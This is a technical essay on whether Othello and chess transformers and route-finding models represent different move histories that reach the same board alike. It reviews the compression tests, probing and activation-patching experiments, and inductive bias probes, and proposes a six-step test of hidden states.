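A small example shows how this affects the compression test. Suppose players come from two equally common pools and play only within their own pool. Two move orders, s and t, lead to the same position. In that position, players in the second pool make a certain legal move 3% of the time, and players in the first pool never make it.

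| | After order s | After order t |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the first pool chooses this order | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Probability that the second pool chooses this order | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Probability that the players are from the second pool | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Ideal probability of the move | 0.006 | 0.024 |
| Accepted at ε = 0.01 | No | Yes |

The third row follows from Bayes' rule. After s, for example, the probability of the second pool is (0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.2. Multiplying this by 0.03 gives 0.006.

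The ideal predictor thus accepts the move after t and rejects it after s, so it can fail the test that Vafa and colleagues use. The result depends partly on which history the test samples from. If the test samples 30 continuations after t and checks them after s, about 52% of the time at least one begins with this move, and the pair fails. If the test samples from s instead, it never samples the move, because the move's probability after s is below the threshold.

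The effect can last beyond the next move. The odds that the players come from the second pool are 1 to 4 after s and 4 to 1 after t. If the two games continue with the same moves, each move multiplies both odds by the same factor, so the odds after t remain 16 times as high. But this difference affects predictions less as the later moves identify the pool more clearly. If those moves multiply both odds by 100, for example, the odds become 25 to 1 and 400 to 1. Another move that only the second pool makes, again 3% of the time, then has a probability of 0.029 in one game and 0.030 in the other.

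Lowering ε below 0.006 would let the ideal predictor pass in this example. With a real network, though, a very low threshold may also let in illegal moves.

To predict perfectly in this example, a model needs only the position and one number, the odds on the two pools. It doesn't need the full list of moves, so two histories that give the same position and the same odds should lead to the same predictions.

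### Player skill inside a chess model

Real players fall into recognisable groups. *Predicting Human Chess Moves* (2025) divides players into seven skill levels and fits a separate model to each. Each model predicts a move from the few moves before it. Choosing the model that matched the player's level improved accuracy by up to 39.1% over the paper's benchmark.

A network can also learn to estimate players' skill from their games. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained transformers to predict the next character in the written records of 16 million human chess games. The records didn't include the players' ratings. Karvonen then trained linear probes on hidden states from turns 25 to 35 to tell players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050. The best probe was right 90.5% of the time, compared with 69.3%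 for a probe on a 16-layer network of the same design with random weights.

To check whether the network used this information, Karvonen averaged its hidden states over 2,000 games between strong players and 2,000 between weak ones, and took the difference as a "skill vector". Adding this vector while the network played raised its win rate against the weakest setting of the chess engine Stockfish from 69.6% to 72.3%. Subtracting it cut the win rate to 11.9%.

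The effect was larger in games that began with 20 random moves. The network won only 16.7% of these, and adding the skill vector raised its win rate to 43.2%. A likely reason is that the network treated the random opening as a sign of weak players and predicted weak moves to match. In line with this, the skill probe classified 99.4% of 4,000 such games as low-skill.

These results show that the network's predictions depend on an estimate of skill as well as on the board, but not that the estimate depends on the moves that led to the position. A position that looks like the result of blunders suggests weak players whatever moves produced it, so the network might infer much of their skill from the position alone. Karvonen didn't compare different move orders that reach the same position. Running the skill probe on pairs of them would show whether move order changes the estimate.

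### How much earlier positions help

A more direct measure is how much a model's predictions of human moves improve when it is given earlier positions as well as the current one. Researchers disagree about whether to include earlier positions. *Maia-2* (2024), a model of human play at different ratings, uses only the current position, on the grounds that any effects of history are "anecdotally small". Leaving history out also reduces the compute needed for training and lets the model work on chess puzzles, which have no preceding game.

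Two of the researchers behind it later helped measure the effect. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained versions of a 5-million-parameter model that received different numbers of past boards. They measured how often the model's top choice was the move the player actually made.

| Past boards given to the model | Human moves predicted |
|---|---|
| 0 | 54.0% |
| 7 | 55.4% |
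| 31 | 55.4% |

The gain of 1.4 percentage points is well above the margin of error of 0.1. It was largest for low-rated players and shrank steadily as ratings rose. The model also received both players' ratings, so the gain is in addition to what ratings contribute to the prediction. Monroe and colleagues suggest that players form plans and reveal weaknesses that make their later moves easier to predict. If so, a player's moves depend on how the position was reached, which adds to the effect in the two-pool example.

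Part of the gain from past boards might come from their supplying some information about the current position that the model's input otherwise lacks. The input lists the pieces on each square but not castling rights or whether en passant is possible. Missing castling rights probably explain little of the gain, because going from 7 to 31 boards would reveal more kings and rooks that had moved and returned, yet it didn't improve accuracy. A fairer comparison would give every version of the model the full position.

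*Otter* (Kumar S, 2026) comes closer to testing whether the best prediction depends only on the position. The board input includes castling rights and en passant, and the model can't choose illegal moves, so any gain from adding other information has to come from choosing better among legal moves. Adding the last 20 moves raised accuracy by 5.24 percentage points, and adding information about the players' clocks raised it by another 2.38 points. Kumar S concludes that ignoring history is the main weakness of models that use only the position.

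That conclusion seems too strong. The full model predicts 55.23% of moves, so the version with neither addition must score about 47.6%. This is well below the 54.0% that Monroe and colleagues reached without any history, though on a different set of games. The move list may partly make up for the model's poor processing of the board.

Even the smaller estimate matters for the compression test, because history could add little to accuracy and still cause the ideal predictor to fail on many pairs. History improves accuracy only when it changes the top choice to the correct move, but a pair can fail the test because an unlikely move's probability crosses 1%. Players may also differ most on unlikely moves.

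### How far this excuses the tournament Othello network

The tournament version of Othello-GPT failed the compression test on almost every pair, but the two-pool argument makes that result much weaker evidence of a flaw in the model. Its training data mixed players whose strength and style the move lists don't record, so its predictions probably should depend to some extent on the path to a position.

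A related objection applies to the distinction scores. Vafa and colleagues measure recall by sampling legal continuations, many of which tournament players would never choose. An ideal predictor of tournament games would give some of those moves a probability below 1%, which the test would count as failing to recognise legal play. Precision would also fall, because rejecting a legal but unpopular move looks like drawing a false distinction between positions. A perfect model of tournament games could therefore score poorly on all three measures.

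But differences between players can't justify predicting illegal moves. No pool of players makes them, so an ideal predictor gives them a probability of zero after every history in the data. The tournament network's top choice was illegal about 5% of the time on ordinary tournament games, and those predictions are errors. Its collapse after detours is also an error, because an odd move might be a good reason to predict weaker play, but weaker players still have to follow the rules.

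Another possible explanation is that the model never learned the difference between an illegal move and a bad one. Balogh and Jelasity argue that next-token training on high-quality games can't teach this difference. If no player in the data makes a certain legal move in a position, its target probability is zero, just as it is for an illegal move, so training doesn't reward the model for telling the two apart there. That would leave the model poorly prepared for the boards that detours produce.

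The argument is right about the target probabilities, but a model can still learn the difference from other positions. A move that is terrible on one board is often good on another, and a model that learns the general rule can apply it to both. Karvonen's chess network seems to have largely done this. Subtracting the skill vector made it play much worse, yet over 98% of its moves remained legal. A network trained on human games can therefore play badly while rarely breaking the rules. Other such edits might produce more illegal moves, since Karvonen only accepted edits that met this standard.

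The amount of data is probably a large part of the explanation. Karvonen suspected this from the start and trained a 16-layer chess network on about 120 times as many games as the tournament Othello network had. The chess network made legal moves 99.8% of the time. Balogh and Jelasity's results also suggest that the amount of data matters. The table shows the share of games in which their chess models, trained only to predict the next token, made at least one illegal move against an opponent playing random legal moves.

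| Training games | Number | Games with an illegal move |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 500,000 | 95% |
| Random | 2 million | 85% |
| Random | 10 million | 67% |
| High-quality collection | 500,000 | 82% |
| Stockfish against other engines | 8 million | 15% |
| Human games from Lichess | 16 million | 11% |

Among the models trained on random games, where only the amount of data changes, training on more games clearly helps. The other rows also differ in who was playing, so they don't isolate the effect of dataset size. Still, the models trained on 500,000 games made legal moves about 95% to 97% of the time on ordinary test games, close to the tournament Othello network's rate.

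The tournament network's compression score of zero is probably weak evidence of how far its use of history departs from the ideal, while its illegal moves suggest that it learned the rules poorly. Some of its failures on transposing histories probably come from the same errors, but the published scores don't distinguish these failures from those caused by reasonable guesses about the players.

### Separating useful history from mistakes

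Training the same network on only about 140,000 random games, as many as there were tournament games, would separate the effect of human play from the effect of scarce data. The ideal predictor for random games depends only on the position, so a low compression score would have to come from poor learning. A high score would suggest that something about tournament play lowers the score.

Training on games by a single program that plays well and chooses its moves from the position alone would also help. Like human games, these would contain few bad moves, but the moves leading to a position would carry no information about the players. The Stockfish games in the table don't quite meet this condition, because Stockfish faced engines of varying strength and the earlier moves help identify which one was playing.

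Researchers could instead sort the existing network's failures into two kinds and report them separately, which would require no new training. For each failed pair, a program can check whether the move that caused the failure is legal. An illegal move means the network has made a mistake, but if the move is legal, the difference might reflect useful evidence about the players.

Checking legality can't show whether a model's probabilities for legal moves differ by the right amount between move orders. That requires an estimate of the ideal predictor, which researchers could get in common openings by counting the moves players made next after each order. With 1,000 games for each order, the gap between 0.6% and 2.4% in the two-pool example would be about 3.3 times its standard error, large enough to detect. The tournament Othello collections are probably too small for this beyond the first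 few moves, but online chess databases contain billions of games.

For rarer positions, researchers could train two models on the same games, giving one the full position and the other both the position and the move history. The difference between their predictions would estimate how much the move history should matter for a given pair of histories. If the network under test changes its predictions by a similar amount and in the same direction, its use of history is probably justified. If it changes them much more, or shifts probability towards illegal moves, the extra change is an error.

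## How to test the hidden state itself

To find out whether a network merges different paths to the same position, researchers have to compare the hidden states themselves. Comparing predictions is not enough, even against an ideal predictor. The move-copying network showed that very different hidden states can produce matching predictions. Researchers then have to check whether the differences between hidden states affect anything, because two states can lie far apart in directions that no later layer uses.

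Nobody appears to have published such a comparison in an Othello or chess model for different move histories that reach the same position. The six steps below draw mostly on methods from work on these models, on route finding and on search puzzles. The version of Othello-GPT trained on random games is the natural place to start, because the best possible prediction of the next move in those games depends only on the current position.

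### Step 1: collect matched histories

The test needs pairs of different histories that reach the same position after the same number of moves and end in the same move. Otherwise their hidden states would differ simply because the position, move count or last move differed.

The two games should also have the same board one move before the end. If the boards first match after the last move, that move may have flipped different discs in each game. Othello-GPT records the latest flips, so the hidden states would then differ because of a short-lived record that researchers already know about. The two six-move games from the first section avoid this problem because their boards are the same after five moves and White then plays b3 in both.

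Random games alone supply few pairs beyond the opening, and the network may behave unusually in the opening. During the first few moves, the board and the legal moves sometimes become readable at the same layer, and Nanda and colleagues suggest memorisation as a possible explanation.

It is better to build the pairs by swapping two moves by the same player in a random game, then replaying the original and swapped lists. If both are legal and reach the same position, the experimenter can add the same further moves to each. This produces transpositions late in the game as well as early ones. The experimenter can then vary the lag, which is the number of shared moves at the end, to measure how long any trace of the move order lasts.

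Swapping moves tends to produce pairs in which the swapped moves barely affect each other, and these should be easy cases for a network. The sample should therefore include pairs in which the swapped moves capture the same disc, as c3 and c4 both capture d4 in the worked pair, and games that follow different paths for many moves.

In chess, exact matches are rare. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* tested how often a program could reuse its evaluation of a position already reached by another route. When the full position had to match, reuse avoided only 0.02% of evaluations at 1,000 searches and 0.18% at 10,000. If both games end with the same pawn move or capture, their halfmove clocks and repetition counts will match, but their castling rights still need checking.

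Collecting pairs proves nothing by itself, but careless matching can produce false positives in every later step.

A useful safeguard is to test pairs that look alike but aren't equivalent, such as the two chess games with the same board and different castling rights. *The GUI Is Not the State* (2026) uses 800 such pairs to test models that predict phone screens. In each pair, the visible screen and the next action match, but something hidden, such as the clipboard's contents, differs. A network that merges transposing histories because they lead to the same game state should still separate pairs that only look alike.

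### Step 2: compare distances

One test divides the average distance between the two hidden states of a transposing pair by the average distance for control pairs, which reach different positions. The ratio is computed separately at each layer. A ratio near 0 means that the network brings different paths to the same position close together. A ratio near 1 means that different paths to the same position separate the hidden states about as much as different positions do.

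The result depends heavily on the controls. The two lists in a transposing pair often contain the same moves in a different order, while random games of the same length contain different moves. An untrained network averages the embeddings of the moves it attends to, so with random games as controls, it would probably produce a low ratio without having learned anything. A good control pair has two lists of the same moves, with the same kind of swap between them, that end on boards differing in one square.

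In Othello, that difference has to be one of colour. After equally many moves both boards hold equally many discs, so a square that is full on one board and empty on the other always comes with a second mismatch. These two games differ only in the order of White's moves:

| Move | Player | f4 first | Flips | f6 first | Flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Black | f5 | e5 | f5 | e5 |
| 2 | White | f4 | e4 | f6 | e5 |
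| 3 | Black | d3 | d4, e4 | d3 | d4 |
| 4 | White | f6 | f5 | f4 | f5 |
| 5 | Black | g4 | f4 | g4 | f4 |

The final boards agree everywhere except on e5, which is black in the first game and white in the second. White can play c2, c3, c5, f3 or h3 in both games, and also e3 or g3 in the second. As in the b3 pair, each player makes the same moves in both games, but two moves are swapped, and the last move is the same. A full test would use many such controls, each with the same length and last move as the transposing pairs it is compared with.

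Distances can also measure the surplus history directly, as the size of r(h), the part of the hidden state that distinguishes one history from others with the same position. Phua, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Can Transformers Learn to Verify During Backtracking Search?*, prove an identity for a model's predictions that also works for each number in a hidden state. If h and k are independent random histories of the same position, then

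average of ‖r(h)‖² = ½ × average of ‖z(h) − z(k)‖².

Suppose the average squared distance between hidden states is 8 for two histories that reach the same position, and 80 for two random histories of the same length with the same last move. Then history beyond what the position captures accounts for a tenth of the variation in the hidden states. This calculation requires the histories in each pair to be drawn independently. Pairs made by swapping two moves are more alike than independent pairs, so they would make this share look too small.

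Raw distances can mislead because a few directions with large values may dominate them, and because their typical size changes during a game. When Cao and colleagues measured how far Othello-GPT's hidden state moves from one turn to the next, they corrected for the second problem by standardising each distance against 2,000 legal games at the same move number. A score built from these distances ranked a random illegal move above a random legal one 68% of the time, where chance is 50%, so overall distance is only a weak signal even of illegal moves.

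At the last layer, researchers can weight each direction in the hidden state by its effect on the predictions. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) describes a matrix for this, the Fisher information F, which measures how sensitive the token probabilities are to small changes in the hidden state. If two hidden states differ by a small amount δ, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between their predictions, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are, is about ½ δᵀFδ. If the unweighted distance is large and the weighted one is close to zero, the difference has little effect on the next prediction, although it might still affect later ones.

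A low ratio is good evidence that the network represents a position in nearly the same way whichever moves led to it. It can't show that no trace of the move history remains, because a small difference may still be easy for later layers to read.

### Step 3: probe for the move order

One test is to train a linear probe to tell from the hidden state alone which of two moves, such as c3 and c4, came first. The test uses many positions that both orders can reach, with one history of each order for every position. A classifier with only the position as input would give the same answer for both histories and be right about one of them, so chance is exactly 50%.

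The probe must be tested on positions that were not in its training data, and all the positions that follow from one transposing pair must go in the same set, either training or test. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that almost every history has its own hidden state, so a flexible probe could memorise which vector goes with which order. It can succeed on new positions only if the hidden states encode move order consistently. With 1,000 independent test histories, accuracy above about 53% would be hard to attribute to luck.

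Above-chance accuracy shows that a simple classifier can extract surplus history from the hidden state. It doesn't show that the network uses that history, or that training put it there. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026), which tried to recover belief states from transformers trained on artificial processes, shows why an untrained network is a necessary control. In its hardest setting, estimates from the trained network had an average error of 0.00294, and those from an untrained one 0.00293. A summary of the last four tokens gave a much lower error of 0.000401.

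If a probe recovers the move order as accurately from an untrained Othello network as from the trained one, the trace is real but may be left over from the embeddings. If accuracy is lower in the trained network, or falls from layer to layer, the network probably removes some of the history as it computes the board.

The probe could also succeed by detecting errors in how the network represents the board, if the network represents a disc incorrectly more often after one move order than the other. This is still path dependence, but not a stored record of the moves. Repeating the test only on pairs where the board probe gets all 64 squares right in both games removes the clearest cases.

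Failure is harder to interpret, because the trace may be nonlinear or too faint for the probe to detect. To measure how faint a trace the probe can detect, researchers can add a small fixed vector to the hidden states from one order and lengthen it until the probe succeeds. They should also plot accuracy against lag. The previous-colour circuit described earlier gives less weight to older moves, so any trace it leaves should fade as the shared ending grows.

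### Step 4: look inside and outside the board code

A linear board probe responds to at most 128 of the 512 directions in Othello-GPT's hidden state. If P is the projection onto those directions, each hidden state z splits into Pz, which affects the probe's output, and z − Pz, which does not. The second and third steps can then be repeated on each part.

If the move order shows up in the first part, it affects how strongly the network encodes the board, even when the probe gives the same answers. The network might represent a disc as "strongly black" after one history and "barely black" after another. A trace that appears only in the second part would suggest a separate record of the game. On average, 128 random directions would contain a quarter of the squared difference, so the board directions contain more than their share only if they account for clearly more than 25%.

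Equally accurate board probes can read different directions in the hidden state, so the part that one probe ignores may contain a second copy of the board. Before describing a trace of the move history as separate from the board, researchers should train a new board probe on the ignored part. If it succeeds, they can also remove the directions it reads and repeat the test.

Squares whose contents are easy to guess can also distort the board directions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes how Karvonen and others studied chess models with sparse dictionaries, which break a hidden state into many features that are rarely active together. The best dictionaries scored 0.85 at reconstructing the board, compared with 0.01 for a network with random weights and 0.98 for linear probes on the trained network. But when the count included pieces still on their starting squares,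 a dictionary scored 0.52 even at the first layer, where probes find little about the board. An Othello test should therefore also report results for discs that have flipped at least once, because the network can't infer their colours from who played there.

### Step 5: swap the hidden states

The earlier steps find differences in the network's hidden states but don't show whether those differences affect its predictions. A researcher can test this by running the network on both games of a transposing pair, replacing hidden states in one with those from the other, and measuring how much the predictions change.

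Swapping only the vector at the last move isn't enough, because later layers also attend to the vectors at earlier moves. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) traces a feature in Othello-GPT that described the contents of six squares at the eighth move. Its three largest inputs came from the vectors at moves six, seven and eight, and one of them carried the colour of d2 from move six. If researchers replaced only the vector at move eight, the network could still retrieve such facts from the original game.

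Three swaps at the same layer separate these sources:

| Vectors replaced | What a change in the next prediction suggests |
|---|---|
| Last move only | The vector at the last move holds a trace that later layers use |
| Earlier moves only | Later layers retrieve traces of the path from earlier moves |
| All moves | Nothing new, because the later layers now reproduce the other game's prediction exactly |

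The third swap checks the code and gives the total effect that the other two help to explain. Adding the same continuation to both games and comparing the predictions after each move tracks the effect over several moves. During the continuation, new moves can also attend to the original game's vectors in the layers below the swap. Replacing those too, at every layer and every earlier move, would be the same as running the other game.

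The control pair above shows how large a meaningful effect should be. An ideal predictor of random games gives each legal move a probability of 1/5 in the first game and 1/7 in the second. Replacing all the first game's vectors with the second's should therefore move two sevenths of the probability, or about 29%, to e3 and g3. The KL divergence from the first set of probabilities to the second is ln(7/5), or about 0.34. For a transposing pair the ideal value is zero, so it is useful to compare the two kinds of swap.

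Partial swaps can create false positives because they combine vectors that never occur together. The two b3 games have different boards after four moves, and their earlier vectors should reflect that. Pairing one game's earlier vectors with the other's final vector might disrupt the network's output even if neither game's trace affects it in normal play. Effects that appear only in such mixtures are weak evidence of path dependence in ordinary games.

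A trace may be useful even if editing it leaves the prediction unchanged. The network may hold a second copy or restore the original information, as happened when Li and colleagues edited c4. The trace may also matter only several moves later. The test therefore needs to cover several layers and long continuations.

### Step 6: test for a closed update

Researchers can test for a closed update by freezing the network and training a small helper model to predict the next hidden state from the current one and the next move. They then train a second helper that also receives the previous hidden state. If the second predicts clearly better on new games, the first was probably missing information that the network had retrieved from earlier in the game.

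Most of the method comes from *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*. Running the helper on its own output for several moves is the more demanding test, because small errors accumulate. The paper trains the transformer together with the helper, which changes the transformer's hidden states, so a test of an existing network has to keep the transformer fixed.

A helper can look accurate without having learned an update, because much of the next hidden state comes from the new move's embedding and its place in the list. A third helper that receives only those two inputs should set the baseline. A helper may also fail because it is too small to work out which discs flip, even though the hidden state contains everything it needs. The helpers should therefore vary in size, and any advantage from the previous hidden state should persist as they grow.

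Another check uses transposing pairs whose hidden states at one layer are very close. A tester adds the same move to both games and measures the distance again. If it grows sharply, the network may have retrieved a difference from earlier moves, or it may have magnified the small difference already there. Swapping only the last vectors before the new move between the two games helps to distinguish these explanations, because it exchanges the small difference but leaves the earlier moves in place.

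The move-copying network would pass this step perfectly, and only the second and third steps would reveal what it keeps.

### Similar hidden states in route finding

The most similar published measurements of distance come from models that find routes through a network of nodes. In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained six-layer transformers on two artificial 100-node graphs, one random and one resembling a street map. Each model received a start and a goal and produced the steps between them, with about 97% accuracy. Some models learned to predict only the next step, and others up to four steps at once.

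The researchers compared last-layer hidden states from 4,000 training routes using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular.

| Graph and training | Same goal, same next node | Same goal, different next node | Different goal, same next node | Both different |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, one step | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Random, four steps | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
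| Street, one step | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Street, four steps | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.03 |

Zhong and colleagues interpret the rise in similarity from 0.29 to 0.44 on the random graph as a sign that predicting further ahead compresses different paths into one representation. Their interpretation is less convincing because similarity rose even more, from 0.11 to 0.30, for control routes with the same goal but different next nodes. The gap that depends on the next node therefore shrank from 0.18 to 0.14. On the street graph, the gap grew from 0.13 to 0.20, which is better evidence for their view.

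These routes also share their next node but not necessarily their current one, so they may not be transposing histories. Where the current nodes differ, the correct next steps differ too, so identical hidden states would be a fault. The paper's theory predicts some harmful merging, because training on later steps pulls together the hidden states of routes that share a future step, even if they need different moves now. On the random graph, the average probability of the illegal shortcuts tested roughly quadrupled when training went from one step to four, though it stayed close to 0.01%.

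A second experiment, on Manhattan taxi routes, did compare different paths that reached the same intersection and had the same destination. The model in the last row was also trained with an objective that ties its longer-range predictions to its later hidden states and to the embeddings of the correct future tokens.

| Training | Cosine similarity | Compression precision | Distinction precision |
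|---|---|---|---|
| One token | 0.693 | 0.108 | 0.357 |
| Four tokens | 0.722 | 0.119 | 0.298 |
| Eight tokens | 0.820 | 0.114 | 0.293 |
| Eight tokens, added objective | 0.851 | 0.143 | 0.285 |

These are the right pairs to compare, but there is no baseline from routes that end at different intersections. Without one, a similarity of 0.693 could mean that the model partly merges paths, or that all its hidden states point in similar directions. Going from one token to eight raised similarity by 0.13 and left the compression score almost unchanged, while the distinction score fell. Evidently, more similar vectors don't guarantee more consistent predictions. One-square controls, or their equivalent on a street map, would help explain why.

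### Transplanted histories in search puzzles

Phua and colleagues tested whether a transformer's predictions for the same current state depend on the path that led to it. Their main task was 3-SAT, a puzzle in which a solver must set variables to true or false so that every condition in a list holds. The solver tries values and backtracks when it reaches a contradiction. A six-layer transformer received a log of the solver's earlier decisions, followed by a written description of the current state, and predicted the next action.

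The researchers collected pairs of cases with identical descriptions of the current state but different logs. Across 28,420 pairs from five training runs, the model's top choice was the same for both cases only 71.4% of the time, and the average symmetric KL divergence between its predictions was 1.26. On a graph-colouring puzzle, the top choices matched in 89.1% of 458 pairs. A version that could not attend to earlier decisions made the same top choice every time, as its design guarantees.

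This is strong evidence that a transformer's predictions can depend on the path to a state even when its input spells out that state. Othello-GPT has a harder task, since it must work out the board from the moves. But the experiment swapped the logs in the input and compared only predictions, so it doesn't show where the history was stored or how far apart the hidden states were. Some differences in the predictions may also be harmless, because a solver can often choose among several good variables.

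A narrower test measured only whether the model recognised that it should backtrack. The model ranked a contradictory state above a workable one 94% of the time with the full log and 77% of the time without it. Removing the log also gives the model an unfamiliar kind of input, so not all of this drop reflects reliance on particular past decisions.

The researchers also trained the model to respond similarly to different histories. The difference between the two conditions nearly vanished, but the model then flagged no contradictions at the standard threshold.

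### Interventions in Othello and chess

An experiment in Zhang (2026), *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, appears to test for move history directly. Zhang trained a six-layer transformer on random 6×6 Othello games and broke its calculations into sparse features. One first-layer feature was active exactly when square 19 had not yet appeared in the move list. Zhang calls this sequence history. Switching the feature off at the third move cut the probability of playing square 19 from 40.5% to 21.4%. Switching it off throughout the game kept that probability below 0.11% from the ninth to the thirteenth move.

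The feature is causally important, but it isn't evidence of path dependence. Discs never leave the board in Othello, so "nobody has played on this square" means the same as "this square is empty" for any square outside the centre. The feature therefore has the same value for every move order that reaches a given position.

In another experiment, Zhang changed the network's record of the latest move by swapping the activity of two features. The network then responded as if the last move had been on square 18 instead of square 32. The probability of moves legal only after the real move fell from 12.7% to 0.2%, and the probability of the move legal only after the substitute rose from 0.05% to 14.1%. This shows that the network uses the last move to update its predictions, which any player reading a move list would have to do. All of Zhang's interventions come from a single game, and none compares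 different move sequences that reach the same position.

The same dictionary could still help with a real test. Zhang tried to describe each feature using the board and the last six moves, among other facts. A good candidate for the fifth step would be a feature that depends on the order of earlier moves and still differs between two games after they reach the same position.

The closest chess experiment used Leela, a strong chess program whose network receives the current board and the seven before it. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), researchers replaced the past boards with zeros, copies of the current board, or an invented but valid history. Leela's output usually changed little, but sometimes it changed a lot for reasons they could not identify. They then fine-tuned the network to behave the same with or without past boards, and it remained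 as strong as before.

Leela therefore doesn't need the earlier boards to play well, although they sometimes affected the original network's output. The comparison is only loosely related to Othello-GPT's problem, because Leela is given the board instead of having to reconstruct it from moves. It also measured only the output, and some of the substitute histories could never occur in a real game.

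## Whether the model keeps the whole board or only what decides the legal moves

A hidden state can hold less information than the full position, as well as more. To predict a legal next move, a model needs to know only which moves are legal, and many different boards allow the same moves. A model that kept only the legal moves would treat those boards alike, even though they lead to different games.

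### Boards that allow the same moves

Two histories belong to the same *legal-move group* if the same next moves are legal after both. This grouping is coarser than the equivalence class, which requires continuations of every length to match. In random games, where all legal moves are equally likely, the group alone determines the best prediction of the next move.

The Othello games f5 f6 d3 and f5 f6 c4 show what the grouping leaves out. Their boards differ only in whether Black's latest disc is on d3 or c4, and White's legal moves in both are c3, c5, e3, f4 and g5. If White plays c3, recapturing d4, Black can reply c4 in the first game but not in the second, where c4 is already occupied.

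If a recurrent network's hidden state held only the legal-move group, it would be identical after the two three-move games. If each new state depends only on the previous state and the new move, it would still be identical after c3. The network would then make the same prediction about c4 in both games and be wrong in one, so it can't play correctly if it keeps only the group.

Shai and colleagues point out that a transformer can drop distinctions before its final classifier if they don't affect the next token. It can do this because it can look back at earlier moves. The Othello network trained on random games almost certainly keeps more than the current legal moves somewhere, since it passes the distinction test on long continuations, but its last layer could still hold little more than those moves.

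### The inductive bias probe

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) developed a test of which boards a model treats alike when it learns something new. The test, called the *inductive bias probe*, changes the model's weights, unlike an ordinary probe. An inductive bias is a learner's tendency to generalise in one way rather than another when the data allow both.

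For Othello, the procedure is as follows:

1. Give each board a label of 0 or 1 by tossing a coin. Every history that reaches a board gets that board's label.
2. Pick 100 histories and fine-tune a copy of the model on them, which means training it further to output their labels.
3. Use the fine-tuned copy to label histories outside this set.
4. Repeat with new random labels and a fresh copy until there are 100 fine-tuned copies.
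5. Sample 2,000 histories and measure how often each copy gives two of them the same label.

Because the labels come from coin tosses, a board that the copy hasn't seen has no correct label. But a copy that generalises by board should give the same label to all histories that reach the same board, whatever that label is. For example, if it learns that f5 d6 c3 d3 c4 b3 has label 1, it should also give label 1 to f5 d6 c4 d3 c3 b3.

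Let b(h) be the board after history h, and m(h) the label that a fine-tuned copy gives it. The two scores, averaged over pairs of histories and over copies, are

R-IB = P( m(h) = m(k) | b(h) = b(k) )

D-IB = 1 − P( m(h) = m(k) | b(h) ≠ b(k) ).

R-IB measures whether the copies give the same label to histories that reach the same board, and D-IB measures whether they give different labels to histories that reach different boards. A copy that gives every history the same label has perfect R-IB and the worst possible D-IB.

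Even a perfect learner would give two different boards the same label half the time, because the labels are assigned by coin toss. Vafa and colleagues therefore rescale the scores. In their results table, 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. Their appendix reverses the scale, but the table's version fits the rest of the paper. On that scale, a copy that labelled each history at random would get a D-IB of 1 and an R-IB of 0, so a high D-IB means little without a high R-IB.

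### Results for Othello

The researchers trained five kinds of network to predict the next move in 20 million games: a transformer, two older recurrent designs (RNN and LSTM) and two newer ones (Mamba and Mamba-2). The transformer has 12 layers, so it is a different network from Othello-GPT. After training, each network's top-ranked move was legal more than 99% of the time. For comparison, the researchers also fine-tuned networks that started from random weights.

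| Model | R-IB, untrained | R-IB, trained | D-IB, untrained | D-IB, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.228 | 0.632 | 0.990 | 0.797 |
| LSTM | 0.438 | 0.563 | 0.681 | 0.610 |
| Transformer | 0.708 | 0.703 | 0.843 | 0.624 |
| Mamba | 0.303 | 0.682 | 0.929 | 0.728 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.468 | 0.653 | 0.896 | 0.694 |

Training on Othello made Mamba much more likely to give the same label to move histories that reach the same board. The transformer's R-IB didn't change by more than the margin of error, and its D-IB fell by 0.22. Taken at face value, these scores mean that training made the transformer no better at treating equal boards alike and worse at telling different boards apart.

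Even without training, the transformer scores 0.708 on R-IB, while the RNN scores only 0.228. This is probably because an untrained transformer roughly averages the vectors of the moves, so their order makes little difference, whereas order matters in a recurrent network from the start. If so, Mamba had to learn to ignore irrelevant differences in order, while the transformer could largely do so before training.

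The choice of test games may also raise R-IB. The test set contains 210 ten-move openings and all their shorter beginnings, for 2,100 histories. Black has only four possible first moves, so at least a quarter of the pairs of one-move histories are the same history twice. A network always gives the same output for both histories in such a pair, and the published procedure includes no step for removing these pairs.

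In randomly chosen games, two histories almost never reach the same board unless they contain the same moves, so a model could score well just by comparing sets of moves. Vafa and colleagues tried to rule out this shortcut by building all 210 openings from the same ten moves in different orders. This works for the complete openings but not for their shorter beginnings, which contain different moves. On those, a model that represented which squares were full, but not the colours of the discs, would have perfect R-IB and still separate most pairs of different boards.

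The same design makes it hard to infer from a low D-IB that the hidden state lacks information. Nine out of ten random pairs of these histories differ in length. The transformer's hidden state almost certainly encodes the length, because the network marks each move's place in the list. When a fine-tuned copy gives two histories of different lengths the same label, the hidden state usually contained the difference and the copy didn't use it.

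### Evidence for grouping by legal moves

Vafa and colleagues suggest that their models generalise by grouping together boards with the same legal moves, instead of treating each board separately. Their first evidence comes from fine-tuning models to output the whole board. The predicted boards often contained errors but frequently allowed exactly the same moves as the true boards. The researchers interpret this as a sign that a model often recovers just enough of the board to work out the legal moves.

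This is suggestive, but many mistakes would leave the legal moves unchanged by chance. A model that mistook one of the two three-move boards above for the other would get two squares wrong and still have all five legal moves right. A useful control would add the same number of random errors to true boards and count how often the legal moves stay the same. Only a clearly higher rate for the model would show that it represents the squares that matter for the next move more accurately than the others.

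The second piece of evidence comes from splitting D-IB into two scores, one for pairs of different boards with the same legal moves and one for pairs with different legal moves.

| Model | D-IB, same legal moves | D-IB, different legal moves |
|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.521 | 0.798 |
| LSTM | 0.519 | 0.610 |
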